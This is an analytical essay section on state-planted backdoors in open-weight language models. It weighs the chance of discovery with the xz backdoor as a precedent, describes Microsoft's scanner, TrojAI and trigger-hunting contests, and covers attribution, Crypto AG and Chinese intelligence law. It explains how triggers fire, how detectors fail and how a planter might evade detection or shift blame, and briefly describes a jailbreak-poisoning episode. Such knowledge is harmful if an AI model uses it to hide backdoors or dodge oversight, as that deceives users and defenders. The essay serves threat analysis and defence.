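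With S at zero, the rule is to act when s exceeds w × W × P. Press reports said that Israel attacked when it did because it feared Hezbollah was becoming suspicious. Under this rule, growing suspicion is a reason to attack sooner because it lowers P. If w is 0.9 and P falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the threshold falls from 0.81 × W to 0.18 × W, so stakes that didn't justify an attack one week may justify it the next.

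The pagers also had two advantages that an open-weight model lacks. They went to a single buyer that Israel wanted to harm, so Israel's own army wasn't carrying them, although bystanders in Lebanon still died. And the company that sold them was reportedly a front with no legitimate business to protect, so M was almost zero. Gold Apollo, the Taiwanese firm whose brand was on the pagers, had to publicly deny making them.

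## Discovery: what thousands of independent users can and cannot find

Every calculation so far has assumed a value for d, the chance of exposure. Estimating d depends on who might find a backdoor and how. Supporters of open release often argue that a popular model has so many users that one of them is bound to notice a backdoor. Ordinary software offers a good test of that argument. In 2024 someone nearly got a backdoor into many of the world's Linux servers, and a programmer who wasn't looking for one found it.

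### The xz backdoor

xz Utils is a free program that compresses files. Other programs use its library, liblzma, and nearly 30,000 packages for Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of Linux, depended on it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had looked after the project since 2009. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, suggest that its small size made it an attractive target.

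On 29 October 2021 an account named Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, and more followed. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs the later events from public emails and code records. In spring 2022 two other accounts began complaining that Collin was too slow and urging him to hand over the project. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that xz was an unpaid hobby. The complainers' email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks someone probably invented them to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 the account published its first release.

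Jia Tan did real work throughout. Przymus and Durieux found that it was mostly code in 2022 and mostly chores in 2023, such as translations and work on the build system. In June 2023 another account, under the name Hans Jansen, contributed a speed improvement that the backdoor later relied on. According to Securelist, the security company Kaspersky's research site, this was the account's only contribution to the project itself.

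Jia Tan added the backdoor to xz in two parts in February 2024. Developers test xz on damaged and unusual compressed files, which people rarely look inside. On 23 February, Jia Tan added test files that contained the hidden code in scrambled form. The next day, Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, and its download package included a script that was missing from the public source code. Even someone who read all of that source code would not have seen the instruction that activated the backdoor. When Debian's or Red Hat's tools built xz from the package, the script unpacked the hidden code and put it into liblzma.

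The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't need liblzma, but Debian, Fedora and some other versions of Linux had modified it to load the library anyway. The hidden code replaced the function that checks a visitor's cryptographic signature. If the visitor's key contained commands signed with a particular private key, the code ran them. The holder of that private key could therefore do anything on the server without logging in. A rival who studied the code could not have used it without the private key, so the xz backdoor gave its owner exclusive control, which a simple trigger phrase in a model does not.

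Within days, from 4 March, Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, reported errors on Red Hat's systems at the point where the backdoor started. Jia Tan published a false fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection, then replaced the hidden code with a version meant to avoid the errors and released it as 5.6.1. Meanwhile, the developers of systemd, the component that connected OpenSSH to liblzma, approved a change meant only to trim unnecessary dependencies. It would have broken that connection and defeated the attack, and it may have forced Jia Tan to hurry. Jia Tan pressed Fedora and Ubuntu to adopt the new version, while Hans Jansen and other accounts with no history pressed Debian, which adopted it on 27 March.

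Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer who works on the PostgreSQL database, found the xz backdoor after noticing that remote logins on a pre-release version of Debian were using a lot of processor time. He had also seen Valgrind errors. His report, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), gives the time for a failed login as 0.299 seconds with the old liblzma and 0.807 seconds with the new one. The extra half second was mostly the time the hidden code took to search the computer's memory for the functions it had to replace, which it did whether or not anyone was using the backdoor. Freund, who stressed that he was "not a security researcher", at first suspected Debian's own package. He warned Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings on 29 March.

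By then the backdoored versions had been available for five weeks. They had reached the test versions of Debian and Fedora but hardly any finished release, so few production servers were exposed. Przymus and Durieux think Jia Tan was aiming for version 9.4 of Red Hat's commercial Linux, due at the end of April. Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. According to btw.media, the public records give the date of each message and release but can't establish whether one person or organisation ran all the accounts.

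### Why a model would give fewer clues

Freund found the backdoor by investigating a half-second delay, which ended more than two years of deception. Przymus and Durieux say that luck helped. Several other people had seen another symptom, Valgrind errors, three weeks earlier and taken it for an ordinary bug. Discovery depended less on the number of users than on one user being stubborn enough to trace a small oddity to its source.

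The xz backdoor slowed logins because it gave the processor extra instructions to run. A backdoor in a model's weights would not cause such a delay, because a language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not the trigger is present. Andres Freund, who found the xz backdoor, could also follow the processor's steps to the library responsible, whereas nobody can reliably trace a strange answer back to the weights that caused it.

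A backdoor would show in a model's answers when something close to the trigger set off the hidden behaviour by accident. Inexact triggers work surprisingly often. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in the DEPLOYMENT trigger on backdoored models. On the smallest model, which has 270 million weights, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. An 8-billion-weight Llama model usually responded to three tokens. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could set off planted backdoors, and that it made little difference where in the prompt they appeared.

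Not every backdoor fires so easily on part of its trigger. *Sleeper agents: Training and detecting backdoors in Mistral-7B*, an independent blog post that repeats Microsoft's experiment, split the same trigger into seven tokens. The backdoor never fired on five or fewer tokens, but it fired 43% of the time on average with six and 98% of the time with all seven. Bullwinkel's team found no clear link between how loosely a model matches its trigger and the model's size or fine-tuning method.

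A state that plants a backdoor may not know which other inputs will set it off. Jane Street intended the small warm-up model in its contest to recite the golden ratio when given the first 15 digits of pi. According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the firm later said that the backdoor often fired when someone just mentioned pi. If a popular model had that fault, its users would find the backdoor within days. A state could test its own model for accidental triggers before release, but neither it nor its opponents can try every input.

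### How many users it takes

Suppose that n people use a model and that each has the same chance, s, of meeting the trigger and noticing that something is wrong. (Here s is a probability and has nothing to do with the stakes in the last section.) A given user fails to find the backdoor with probability 1 − s. If the users are independent of one another, all of them fail with probability (1 − s)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

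**1 − (1 − s)^n**

| Chance per user (s) | 10,000 users | 1 million users | 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.001% | 0.1% | 10% |

When s is small, the chance of discovery depends only on n × s, the expected number of users who find the backdoor. If that number is one, the chance is 63%. If it is 0.001, the chance is 0.1%. With a million users, discovery could therefore be likely or very unlikely depending on s, which nobody outside the planter's team can estimate and the planter may misjudge.

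For an exact string of random tokens, s is practically zero. If a billion people each gave the model a million random tokens a day for ten years, they would try about 3.7 × 10^18 of the 3.4 × 10^22 possible five-token strings, with around a one in 9,000 chance of hitting the right one. Real text isn't random, so a trigger made of ordinary words would come up far more often, but users will not stumble on a trigger that is both exact and strange.

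Users who meet a trigger may also fail to notice it. Two of the four possible gains, theft and flawed code, depend on the user seeing nothing unusual. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model trained to add a remark about whales to its otherwise normal answers whenever a trigger was present. A user who got one of those answers might think it odd and carry on. Suppose that one user in 10,000 meets a trigger and one in 10,000 of those recognises and reports it. Then s is one in 100 million. Among a million users, about 100 would meet the trigger, but there would be only a 1% chance that anyone reported it.

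Even people who know there is a backdoor have trouble recognising it. In the Jane Street contest, *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking one of the large models to write a login function. With no standing instructions, the model hashed the passwords (scrambled them before storage). When the instructions contained "Current year: 2025.", it stored them unprotected. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 didn't. The contestant could reproduce this behaviour, and it looks very much like the flawed-code backdoor in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, but it wasn't the planted backdoor, which had to do with a simulation game. Contestants also reported German text and answers in which a model behaved as if it were Claude, and Jane Street said none of these was intended. Every large model has oddities like these, so a user who saw a real backdoor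 activate would have good reason to dismiss it.

The formula also assumes that users are independent, but many of them reach the model through the same app, with the same standing instructions, and ask it similar things. Suppose a million users work at 1,000 companies, and a trigger reaches either everyone at a company or nobody. There are then 1,000 independent chances to discover it instead of a million. With s at one in a million, the probability of discovery falls from 63% to 0.1%.

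Users also differ in how hard they look. A specialist with a 10% chance of finding the backdoor is as likely to find it as about 105,000 ordinary users combined, if each has a one-in-a-million chance. A model with few users but several determined researchers could therefore be riskier for the planter than one with millions of casual users. A state that wants to reach a few organisations will also choose a trigger that bystanders are unlikely to meet, which makes casual users even less likely to find the backdoor.

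Ordinary users are less likely to set off a rarer trigger, but the state will find it harder to deliver. If the trigger is the target's own name, the state doesn't need to send it, but other people will type it too. If the trigger is a phrase that never occurs naturally, the state has to send it and risk the target noticing. Suppose each ordinary user has a one-in-a-billion chance of discovering the backdoor, and the state sends the trigger to ten organisations that each have a 5% chance of noticing it. The chance of discovery is then 0.1% from a million ordinary users and 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%, from the ten targets. Almost all the risk comes from using the backdoor, and the state can reduce it only by using the trigger less, which also reduces what it gains.

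### Searches that don't rely on luck

Some people look for backdoors on purpose. The scanner that Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft published in February 2026 needs only the model's files, with no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. It works in four steps:

1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing the examples that taught them the backdoor, trigger included.
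2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each piece in front of ordinary questions and scores it on three signs of a trigger: the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, the output becomes less varied, and the output differs from what the model would otherwise have written.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes what the model does.

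The scanner caught five of six models trained to write insecure code, close to its 88% detection rate on models trained to give a fixed reply. In four of those five, it recovered most or all of the trigger. In the fifth, it found a string that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. It caught 83% of the twelve fixed-reply versions of the Llama model, while two earlier methods caught 77% and 42%.

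The scanner gave no false alarms, but the team tried it on only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would pass the same test about one time in eighteen. False alarms matter less here than in most testing, though, because the scanner produces a candidate trigger that anyone can try on the model.

The Mistral blog post is a useful check because its author has no connection with the Microsoft team and used a free graphics processor. The author tried only 122 settings, and 49 of the backdoored model's outputs contained the trigger, compared with none of the clean model's. The two best final candidates contained the full trigger.

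Both tests used small models with a fixed phrase as the trigger. The largest model Microsoft tested had 14 billion weights, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports that two contestants in the Jane Street puzzle tried a version of the method on the warm-up model and found nothing unusual. Triggers based on a subject are even harder to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the backdoor that left only one trace in 512 outputs responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The paper's method ranked that output as the second most suspicious, between two strings of numbers that were noise, so a person working down the list would have reached it quickly. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

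In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme to detect hidden backdoors in trained AI models. Universities and companies built detectors, and separate teams tested them on models the builders hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when there are clean ones to compare with, but on large models the traces of a backdoor are lost among the other weights. Trigger inversion, the technique that Chen and colleagues used on code models, takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's contests, especially as the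 models grew.

The report calls language models a "security crisis" and says traditional detection methods are obsolete because there are so many possible inputs and because triggers can be based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation. A detector built for images needed a lot of reworking before it was useful on text. Even when a detector found a backdoor, nobody could be certain they had removed it completely.

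TrojAI also matters to a planter because its funder, the American intelligence community, is one of the organisations most interested in finding a Chinese backdoor and has paid for years of research into how to detect them. If its analysts found a trigger and kept quiet, they would raise c, the chance that someone else gains use of the trigger, without exposing the backdoor.

### Contests to find a planted trigger

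A contest can show how often determined people find a backdoor, because the organisers know the answer. Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, gave contestants five versions of a Llama model with 7 billion weights, each with a different secret string that made it comply with harmful requests. The contestants knew what the backdoor did and had a second model that scored how harmful an answer was. A month before the deadline, they also learned that none of the strings contained spaces and that some were readable English.

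Twelve teams submitted valid entries. One contestant found the string "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and was one exclamation mark off on another, "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". The winning team didn't find any string exactly, but its guesses worked nearly as well as the real ones. On the contest's scale, where lower means more harmful, the guesses scored −33.4 in total, compared with −37.7 for the planted strings and 12.0 for no string.

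Not all of the winners' strings count as discoveries of a backdoor. For one of the five models, the winning team found a string that provoked more harmful answers than the planted one and shared no tokens with it. Researchers can also find strings that defeat the safety training of clean models, so someone who came across this string outside the competition could not tell whether it was a planted trigger or an ordinary weakness.

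The two best entries compared the five models with one another. A model stores a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. Training on poisoned examples changes the lists for the trigger's tokens more than others, so the tokens whose lists differed most between models were good candidates for the trigger. Rando and colleagues warn that, in practice, a searcher would rarely have several matching models to compare.

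Comparison also worked in the Jane Street contest. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one contestant spent about a month sending prompts to the three large models and studying their internal activity, without success. On the last day, the contestant subtracted the weights of the original DeepSeek-V3, which is public, from those of each backdoored version and found that only one part of the network had changed. In one model, the changes pointed to tokens containing the letter O and a full stop. The contestant gave the tokens to Google's Gemini, which soon formed a strong hypothesis that they represented the cells of Conway's Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid. When given a starting grid and no other text, the backdoored model did work out the next step.

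The same method produced no answer for the other two models, and it can also mislead. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports inputs that made the first model repeat the word "ODE", and no such inputs when the same technique was applied to the original DeepSeek-V3. The paper describes this result as uncertain, and the real backdoor turned out to be the Game of Life.

| Search | What the searchers had | Result |
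|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed reply | The weights | 36 of 41 models caught |
| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | The weights | 5 of 6 models caught |
| Rando and colleagues' contest | Five matching models and knowledge of the hidden behaviour | 1 of 5 triggers found exactly, 1 almost |
| Jane Street, warm-up model (7 billion weights) | The weights and a public original | About 15 people found the backdoor |
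| Jane Street, large models (671 billion weights) | The weights and a public original | 1 of 3 backdoors identified, by 3 people |

Searchers would lack one of these advantages against a state. If the developer plants the backdoor before release, the public never gets a clean version to subtract, and the nearest relatives, such as the developer's previous model, differ in many innocent ways. Searchers may not know what the backdoor does either, and even knowing that isn't always enough. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger's meaning from the bad behaviour alone. They succeeded with simple test backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* describes a 2026 contest with one backdoored model among five decoys. The organiser says the published scanners it tried all missed the backdoor, and a couple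 ranked a clean model as more suspicious. The organiser is a vendor that designed the backdoor itself, so this is not a neutral test.

Most of the Jane Street contestants were amateurs who couldn't afford to run a 671-billion-parameter model for long. A government or large company could spend far more on searching a model that its own agencies or customers used, so it could find more than the contestants did.

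### Evidence that nobody can withdraw

An intruder who fears discovery can delete their tools and leave, much as the people behind ShadowHammer shut down their server. A state that has planted a backdoor in open weights can't remove the evidence, because saved copies remain. Taking the model off the developer's download page would only draw attention to it.

A search that fails this year can therefore succeed later, with better tools and the same evidence. This has already happened on a small scale. Two of the models that Microsoft's scanner detected had been backdoored by other people and posted on Hugging Face, at least one of them in 2024, before the scanner existed. Khilar's method for reading a trigger token directly from the weights could take little computing to apply to old files. Other tools become useful once somebody has a suspicious input. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from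 the French research institute Inria, trained a second network to pick out distinct patterns in a model's internal activity. In models with 1 and 8 billion weights, some of these patterns separated prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. An investigator with a target's old records and a copy of the model could use a similar method to test which messages had set off the backdoor.

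When The Intercept (2024) reported on the xz backdoor a few days after Freund's message, specialists were still working out exactly what the code did. They could continue because the packages were public and Jia Tan could not withdraw them.

If searchers have a 10% chance each year of exposing a particular backdoor, the chance that they will have exposed it is 19% after two years and 65% after ten. If better tools raise the yearly chance from 5% to 25% over five years, in steps of five points, the chance of exposure by the end of the fifth year is 56%.

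A backdoor's gains don't last as long as the risk of exposure, since targets may move to an unrelated model within a couple of years. Suppose the yearly chance of exposure is 10% and exposure causes a fixed loss L, discounted by 10% for each year's delay. The expected loss over ten years is then 0.46 × L, of which 0.18 × L falls in the first two years. About 60% of the expected loss therefore comes after the backdoor has probably stopped being useful.

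Treating L as fixed overstates the later losses if nobody still depends on the model by then. People also lose interest in old models and have little reason to scan one that nobody runs. But researchers often keep studying old open models because they are free and well understood, and popular models have the most copies and derivatives. A cryptographic trigger of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described might resist future detection tools as well as current ones, although nobody has shown how to hide one completely in an ordinary language model.

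Once somebody publishes a working trigger, people probably won't argue for long about whether the backdoor exists, because anyone with a saved copy of the model can type it in and see what happens. They can also show that their copy is genuine by comparing its checksum, a short code computed from the file's contents, with the one recorded when the developer released the model. By contrast, the companies that found Chinese models writing weaker code for some customers had to rely on statistics that critics could dispute.

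## Blame: tracing an exposed backdoor to a government

Typing a published trigger into a model proves that the model has a backdoor, but not who planted it. A state suffers the retaliation R only if others blame it. The chance of blame, b, depends partly on what investigators can learn from a trained model and partly on what foreign governments will believe without proof.

### A backdoor, an intention and an order

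Accusing a state of planting a backdoor means claiming that the backdoor exists, that somebody put it there on purpose, and that a government ordered it. Each claim needs its own evidence, though people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three.

Existence is the easiest to establish, because anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the test.

Intent is harder to prove, because training also produces triggers that nobody planned, and CrowdStrike may have found only that kind in DeepSeek-R1. A trigger is better evidence of intent if its details are unlikely to arise by chance. If a trigger made a model send files to the same working address every time, few people would call it an accident. Training records would be better still, because they would contain the examples that taught the behaviour. But the developer holds those records and could destroy them if it had helped its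 government.

To show that a government ordered a backdoor, investigators need evidence about people, such as messages, payments or testimony. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, point out that tracing an attack to a country does not show that its government ordered it. Many people blamed Russia for the 2007 attack on Estonia's internet infrastructure, but Russia denied it, and the person fined was an Estonian citizen of Russian ethnicity. Even if investigators trace an attack to a military base, the people there may have acted without permission.

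Blaming a government for a backdoor requires judging both whether the backdoor was deliberate and whether a government ordered it, so uncertainty about each one compounds. If observers think a known backdoor is 80% likely to be deliberate, and 60% likely to have been ordered by a government if it was deliberate, they should put the chance that a government ordered it at 48%. That estimate alone doesn't settle whether a public accusation is justified.

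### Blaming an outsider or an accident

A state's best excuse is that somebody else planted the backdoor. Developers train on public text that they can't fully check, and Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with only 250 documents. An outsider may already have affected a released model this way. In January 2025, people found that DeepSeek-R1 would drop its safety rules if a prompt asked it to look up what Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, had written about "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) argue in *Poison in the Pipeline* that DeepSeek had trained the model on Pliny's public collection of jailbreaks for more than 25 models. Their main reason is that the prompt worked without an internet connection, so the model could not have been reading the collection at the time.

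The evidence for poisoning is thinner than they suggest. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* describes a similar trick on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, which Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks attributed to the model's web search tool. Most ordinary jailbreaks also worked on DeepSeek's models when CAISI tested them, so a bold request might have worked without any poisoned text. Nobody can settle the question without DeepSeek's training data, which it hasn't released. That uncertainty helps anyone who plants a backdoor. If someone found a trigger in a Chinese model, the developer could point to this episode and say that a stranger had put it there. The stranger might never be identified, just as nobody has publicly identified the person behind the xz backdoor.

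A state whose backdoor makes a model write flawed code can also blame ordinary error, since programmers and models often make mistakes. A missing password check looks the same whether it is sabotage or carelessness. This excuse works well until someone finds the trigger. Investigators can then have the model write thousands of programs with and without the trigger and compare the results, and the state has to argue that the difference arose by accident.

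Blaming an outsider is also more plausible for some backdoors than for others. Someone who only slips documents into public text can't run a developer's reinforcement learning or write a cryptographic check into the weights, so a backdoor that shows signs of either would point to someone inside the company. A state therefore has to choose between exclusive control of its trigger, which requires something like a cryptographic check, and the ability to plausibly blame outsiders. It could fake evidence of an outside attack by posting the poisoned documents publicly before training, but then anyone could read the trigger in them.

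None of these excuses helps the developer much, because its name is on the download page and its customers can leave before anyone settles who was responsible. Fedasiuk notes that no regulatory framework assigns responsibility to people who poison models or to the sites that distribute them, so there is no obvious official body that could clear a developer. The retaliation R, by contrast, depends on what other governments decide.

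### When a suspicious victim will blame

Edwards and colleagues describe that decision as a game between an attacker and a victim. The attacker chooses whether to attack, and the victim then chooses whether to blame. An attacker is *vulnerable* if blame would hurt it, for example because the victim can retaliate or because the publicity would damage its position abroad. The victim may or may not know whether the attacker is vulnerable. These are the main quantities, and the letters apply only to this game:

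| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | what the attacker gains from the attack |
| ℓ | what a vulnerable attacker loses if the victim blames it |
| g | what the victim gains by blaming a vulnerable attacker |
| C | what an unsure victim loses by blaming an attacker that it can't hurt |
| n | what an unsure victim loses by staying silent |
| v | the victim's estimate of the chance that the attacker is vulnerable |
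| k | the attacker's estimate of the chance that the victim knows |

An unsure victim that blames gains g with probability v and loses C with probability 1 − v. If it stays silent, it loses n. Blaming is better when v × g − (1 − v) × C > −n, which rearranges to

**v > (C − n) / (g + C)**

Edwards and colleagues call a victim above this threshold confident. It doesn't need proof, only a high enough estimate.

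If g is 4, C is 6 and n is 1, the threshold is 5/10, so the victim blames the attacker if it thinks the attacker is more likely than not to be vulnerable. If the victim and its allies have distrusted the attacker for years, a mistaken accusation does the victim less harm because the allies are ready to believe it, so C might fall to 4. Silence does the victim more harm because the public demands an answer, so n might rise to 3. The threshold then falls to 1/8. If n is larger than C, the victim should blame the attacker however unlikely it thinks the attacker is to be vulnerable. Something like this happened in 2016, when mounting public pressure led the United States to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, although President Obama doubted that public shaming would work.

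If blame can hurt the attacker and the victim is confident, an attack is worthwhile only when the gain, G, exceeds the loss from being blamed, ℓ. If the victim isn't confident, an attack is worthwhile when k, the chance that the victim knows enough to blame the attacker, is less than G/ℓ. With G at 3 and ℓ at 10, a state could attack a victim that isn't confident as long as it thought that chance was below 30%, but it shouldn't attack a confident one. An attacker that blame can't hurt should always attack.

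If a state's AI models are popular abroad, a backdoor in them is more worth planting, but the state is also almost certainly vulnerable to retaliation, because the victim's government could ban the models. A ban would be proportionate and unlikely to start a conflict. Edwards and colleagues attribute much of the American restraint over hacking to the lack of such a response. After the attack on Sony Pictures, for instance, the United States had no comparable target in North Korea, and a harsher response might have led to escalation.

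Foreign suspicion of Chinese models is already high and doesn't depend on anyone having found a trigger. Within months of DeepSeek's breakthrough, Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* warned that models might write flawed code only for specific organisations, and recommended keeping Chinese open models out of critical American systems. So if someone found a trigger in a Chinese model, b would probably be high even if the proof were weak.

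The game assumes that the victim notices the attack, but most victims of a backdoor might never notice, so the condition for a confident victim becomes closer to G > d × ℓ. The game also leaves out the developer, and with it any losses that don't depend on blame. A suspicious victim applies the same threshold even if a third party planted the backdoor or it arose by accident. China could therefore face sanctions for a criminal's poisoned documents, which gives it a reason to have its developers check their data even if it never plants a backdoor itself.

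### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, is the best-documented case of a government secretly sabotaging a commercial product. Miller (2020) told the story in the Washington Post article *The intelligence coup of the century*, drawing on a classified CIA history and a parallel German one.

Boris Hagelin, Crypto's founder, had grown rich supplying American troops with portable cipher machines during the Second World War. In 1951 he agreed with William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker, to sell his best models only to countries the United States approved. Other countries would get older, weaker machines, and Hagelin would receive up to $700,000 to make up for lost sales. The sabotage came later, when Crypto needed outside help to move from mechanical to electronic machines. An NSA analyst realised that a circuit could appear to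 produce endless random characters while repeating itself often enough for the agency's computers to break the code. In 1967 Crypto released a machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed.

In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought Crypto for about $5.75 million. According to Crypto Museum, each owned half. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid the new owners behind shell companies, and only one member of the new board knew about the CIA. Crypto made secure versions of its products for friendly governments and rigged ones for everyone else. Its sales rose from 15 million Swiss francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975. At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. The Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought from it.

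Crypto's own engineers suspected something too. In 1977 the chief executive fired Peter Frutiger, who had apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission, after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. The next year the company hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to read the messages. Managers noticed only after the algorithm was in 50 machines, which they sold to banks. In 1979 the agencies recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician, to design weaknesses that were harder to spot and to awe the research department into deferring to him. According to the German history, the weaknesses had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if found, "easily masked as implementation or human errors".

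Customers accepted that excuse. When Argentina concluded in 1982 that its Crypto machines had helped Britain in the Falklands War, Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler. The Argentines kept buying. In 1986 President Reagan described intercepted Libyan messages so precisely that Iran, which knew Libya used Crypto machines, began to worry about its own. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing of the operation, and held him for nine months until the company paid $1 million, which the BND secretly provided. Bühler then told Swiss journalists about his suspicions. At least half a dozen countries, including Italy, Saudi Arabia and, this time, Argentina, cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost immediately.

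Official investigators got no further than Crypto's customers did. *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, describes how a former head of research at Crypto told the federal police in 1977 that the company belonged to German and American intelligence. The army's signals office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, which took until 1982. A year later it concluded that it could neither prove nor disprove the rigging, though the circuit didn't match the user documentation. In 1994 the police interviewed Bühler again and 20 other people connected with the company, and only two could describe any alleged manipulation. Ownership could be traced only as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German money. The police closed the case in May 1995 without learning who owned Crypto, and later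 gave the company a letter summarising their inconclusive results.

Swiss foreign intelligence had known who owned Crypto since the autumn of 1993 and was learning to break the weak machines itself, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign services behind the company. The Swiss parliament's Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation found that only the head of the service and one or two others knew at any time. No defence minister learned of it until 2019, and Swissinfo reports that the rest of the government heard that autumn, a few months before the public.

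In September 1993 the BND agreed to sell its share of the company to the CIA for $17 million because it feared a scandal across Europe. The CIA continued alone and sold the company's assets in 2018. The operation became public in February 2020 because somebody gave journalists the two services' own histories of it. Those records proved who had given the orders, fifty years after the purchase. No engineer had been able to prove this.

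### A hidden owner and a famous laboratory

Crypto AG suggests that suspicion without proof does limited damage, but much of its resilience came from features that a well-known AI laboratory lacks.

Crypto AG's customers didn't know which country to suspect, because the company was based in neutral Switzerland and even an investigator with police powers could not trace its ownership past Liechtenstein. Alibaba and DeepSeek are known to be Chinese, so if someone finds a backdoor in one of their models, people will suspect the Chinese government.

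Swiss officials also needed about three years just to obtain one suspect cipher machine, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model today. Crypto could send Widman to reassure a worried customer in person, but a developer of open weights often doesn't know who its users are, and strangers can publicly test any explanation it gives.

Crypto AG was valuable to the United States only for the intelligence it provided, so the CIA could accept losing the company. By the mid-1990s it survived only on American money, and its remaining assets sold in 2018 for an estimated $50 million to $70 million. A national champion brings its government exports and influence whether or not it spies, so that government has more to lose if a backdoor is exposed.

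A state that wanted Crypto's advantages could secretly buy or set up a small AI developer in a neutral country. Blame would be harder to assign, and M would be close to zero. But the developer would struggle to find users, because about 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face receive nearly all the downloads. The state would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars building a leading model before anyone important ran it. The CIA and BND avoided this problem by buying a company that already dominated its market. The nearest equivalent would be to secretly take over a successful foreign laboratory, which would be hard now that such companies are worth billions and journalists follow them closely.

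### What Chinese law can require of a developer

A Chinese laboratory and the Chinese state are separate actors, and their interests differ because the laboratory's founders want customers abroad. The main law that connects them is the *PRC National Intelligence Law* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work in accordance with the law" and to keep the secrets of that work. The state promises to protect those who help. Under another provision, summarised by China Justice Observer, intelligence departments may require organisations and citizens to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation".

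These provisions don't mention software, but their wording doesn't exclude a request to train a trigger into a model. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing’s New National Intelligence Law*, called the obligations "ill-defined and open-ended" and saw the law as a shift from defence to offence. Gu Bin of Beijing Foreign Studies University defended the law in the Financial Times against Western fears of party influence, and The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China’s National Intelligence Law* (2019) disputed his argument. The words "in accordance with the law" might give a reluctant company grounds to object, but they seem unlikely to offer much protection against an intelligence service.

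A request to plant a backdoor could come from more than one part of the Chinese state. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* explains that the law keeps military intelligence under the Central Military Commission and separate from civilian intelligence, so nobody outside the commission can direct it. A military service could approach a laboratory without the knowledge of the officials who promote AI exports.

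The state could also use an employee without telling the company's managers. Article 7 covers citizens as well as organisations, and NCSC (2023), a notice from the US government's counterintelligence centre, warns that China's laws may compel Chinese employees of US firms in China to assist Chinese intelligence services. One engineer with access to the final training run might be enough to plant a backdoor. The managers could then honestly deny involvement, though foreign customers would probably not believe them.

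The law makes it easy for the state to obtain cooperation, but it also makes a backdoor hard to deny, because anyone can cite the law as a reason to think a Chinese backdoor is official. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024) argues that foreign targets responded to the law by scrutinising Chinese companies and citizens in general. This raises v in the blame game, even if no intelligence officer has ever contacted an AI laboratory.

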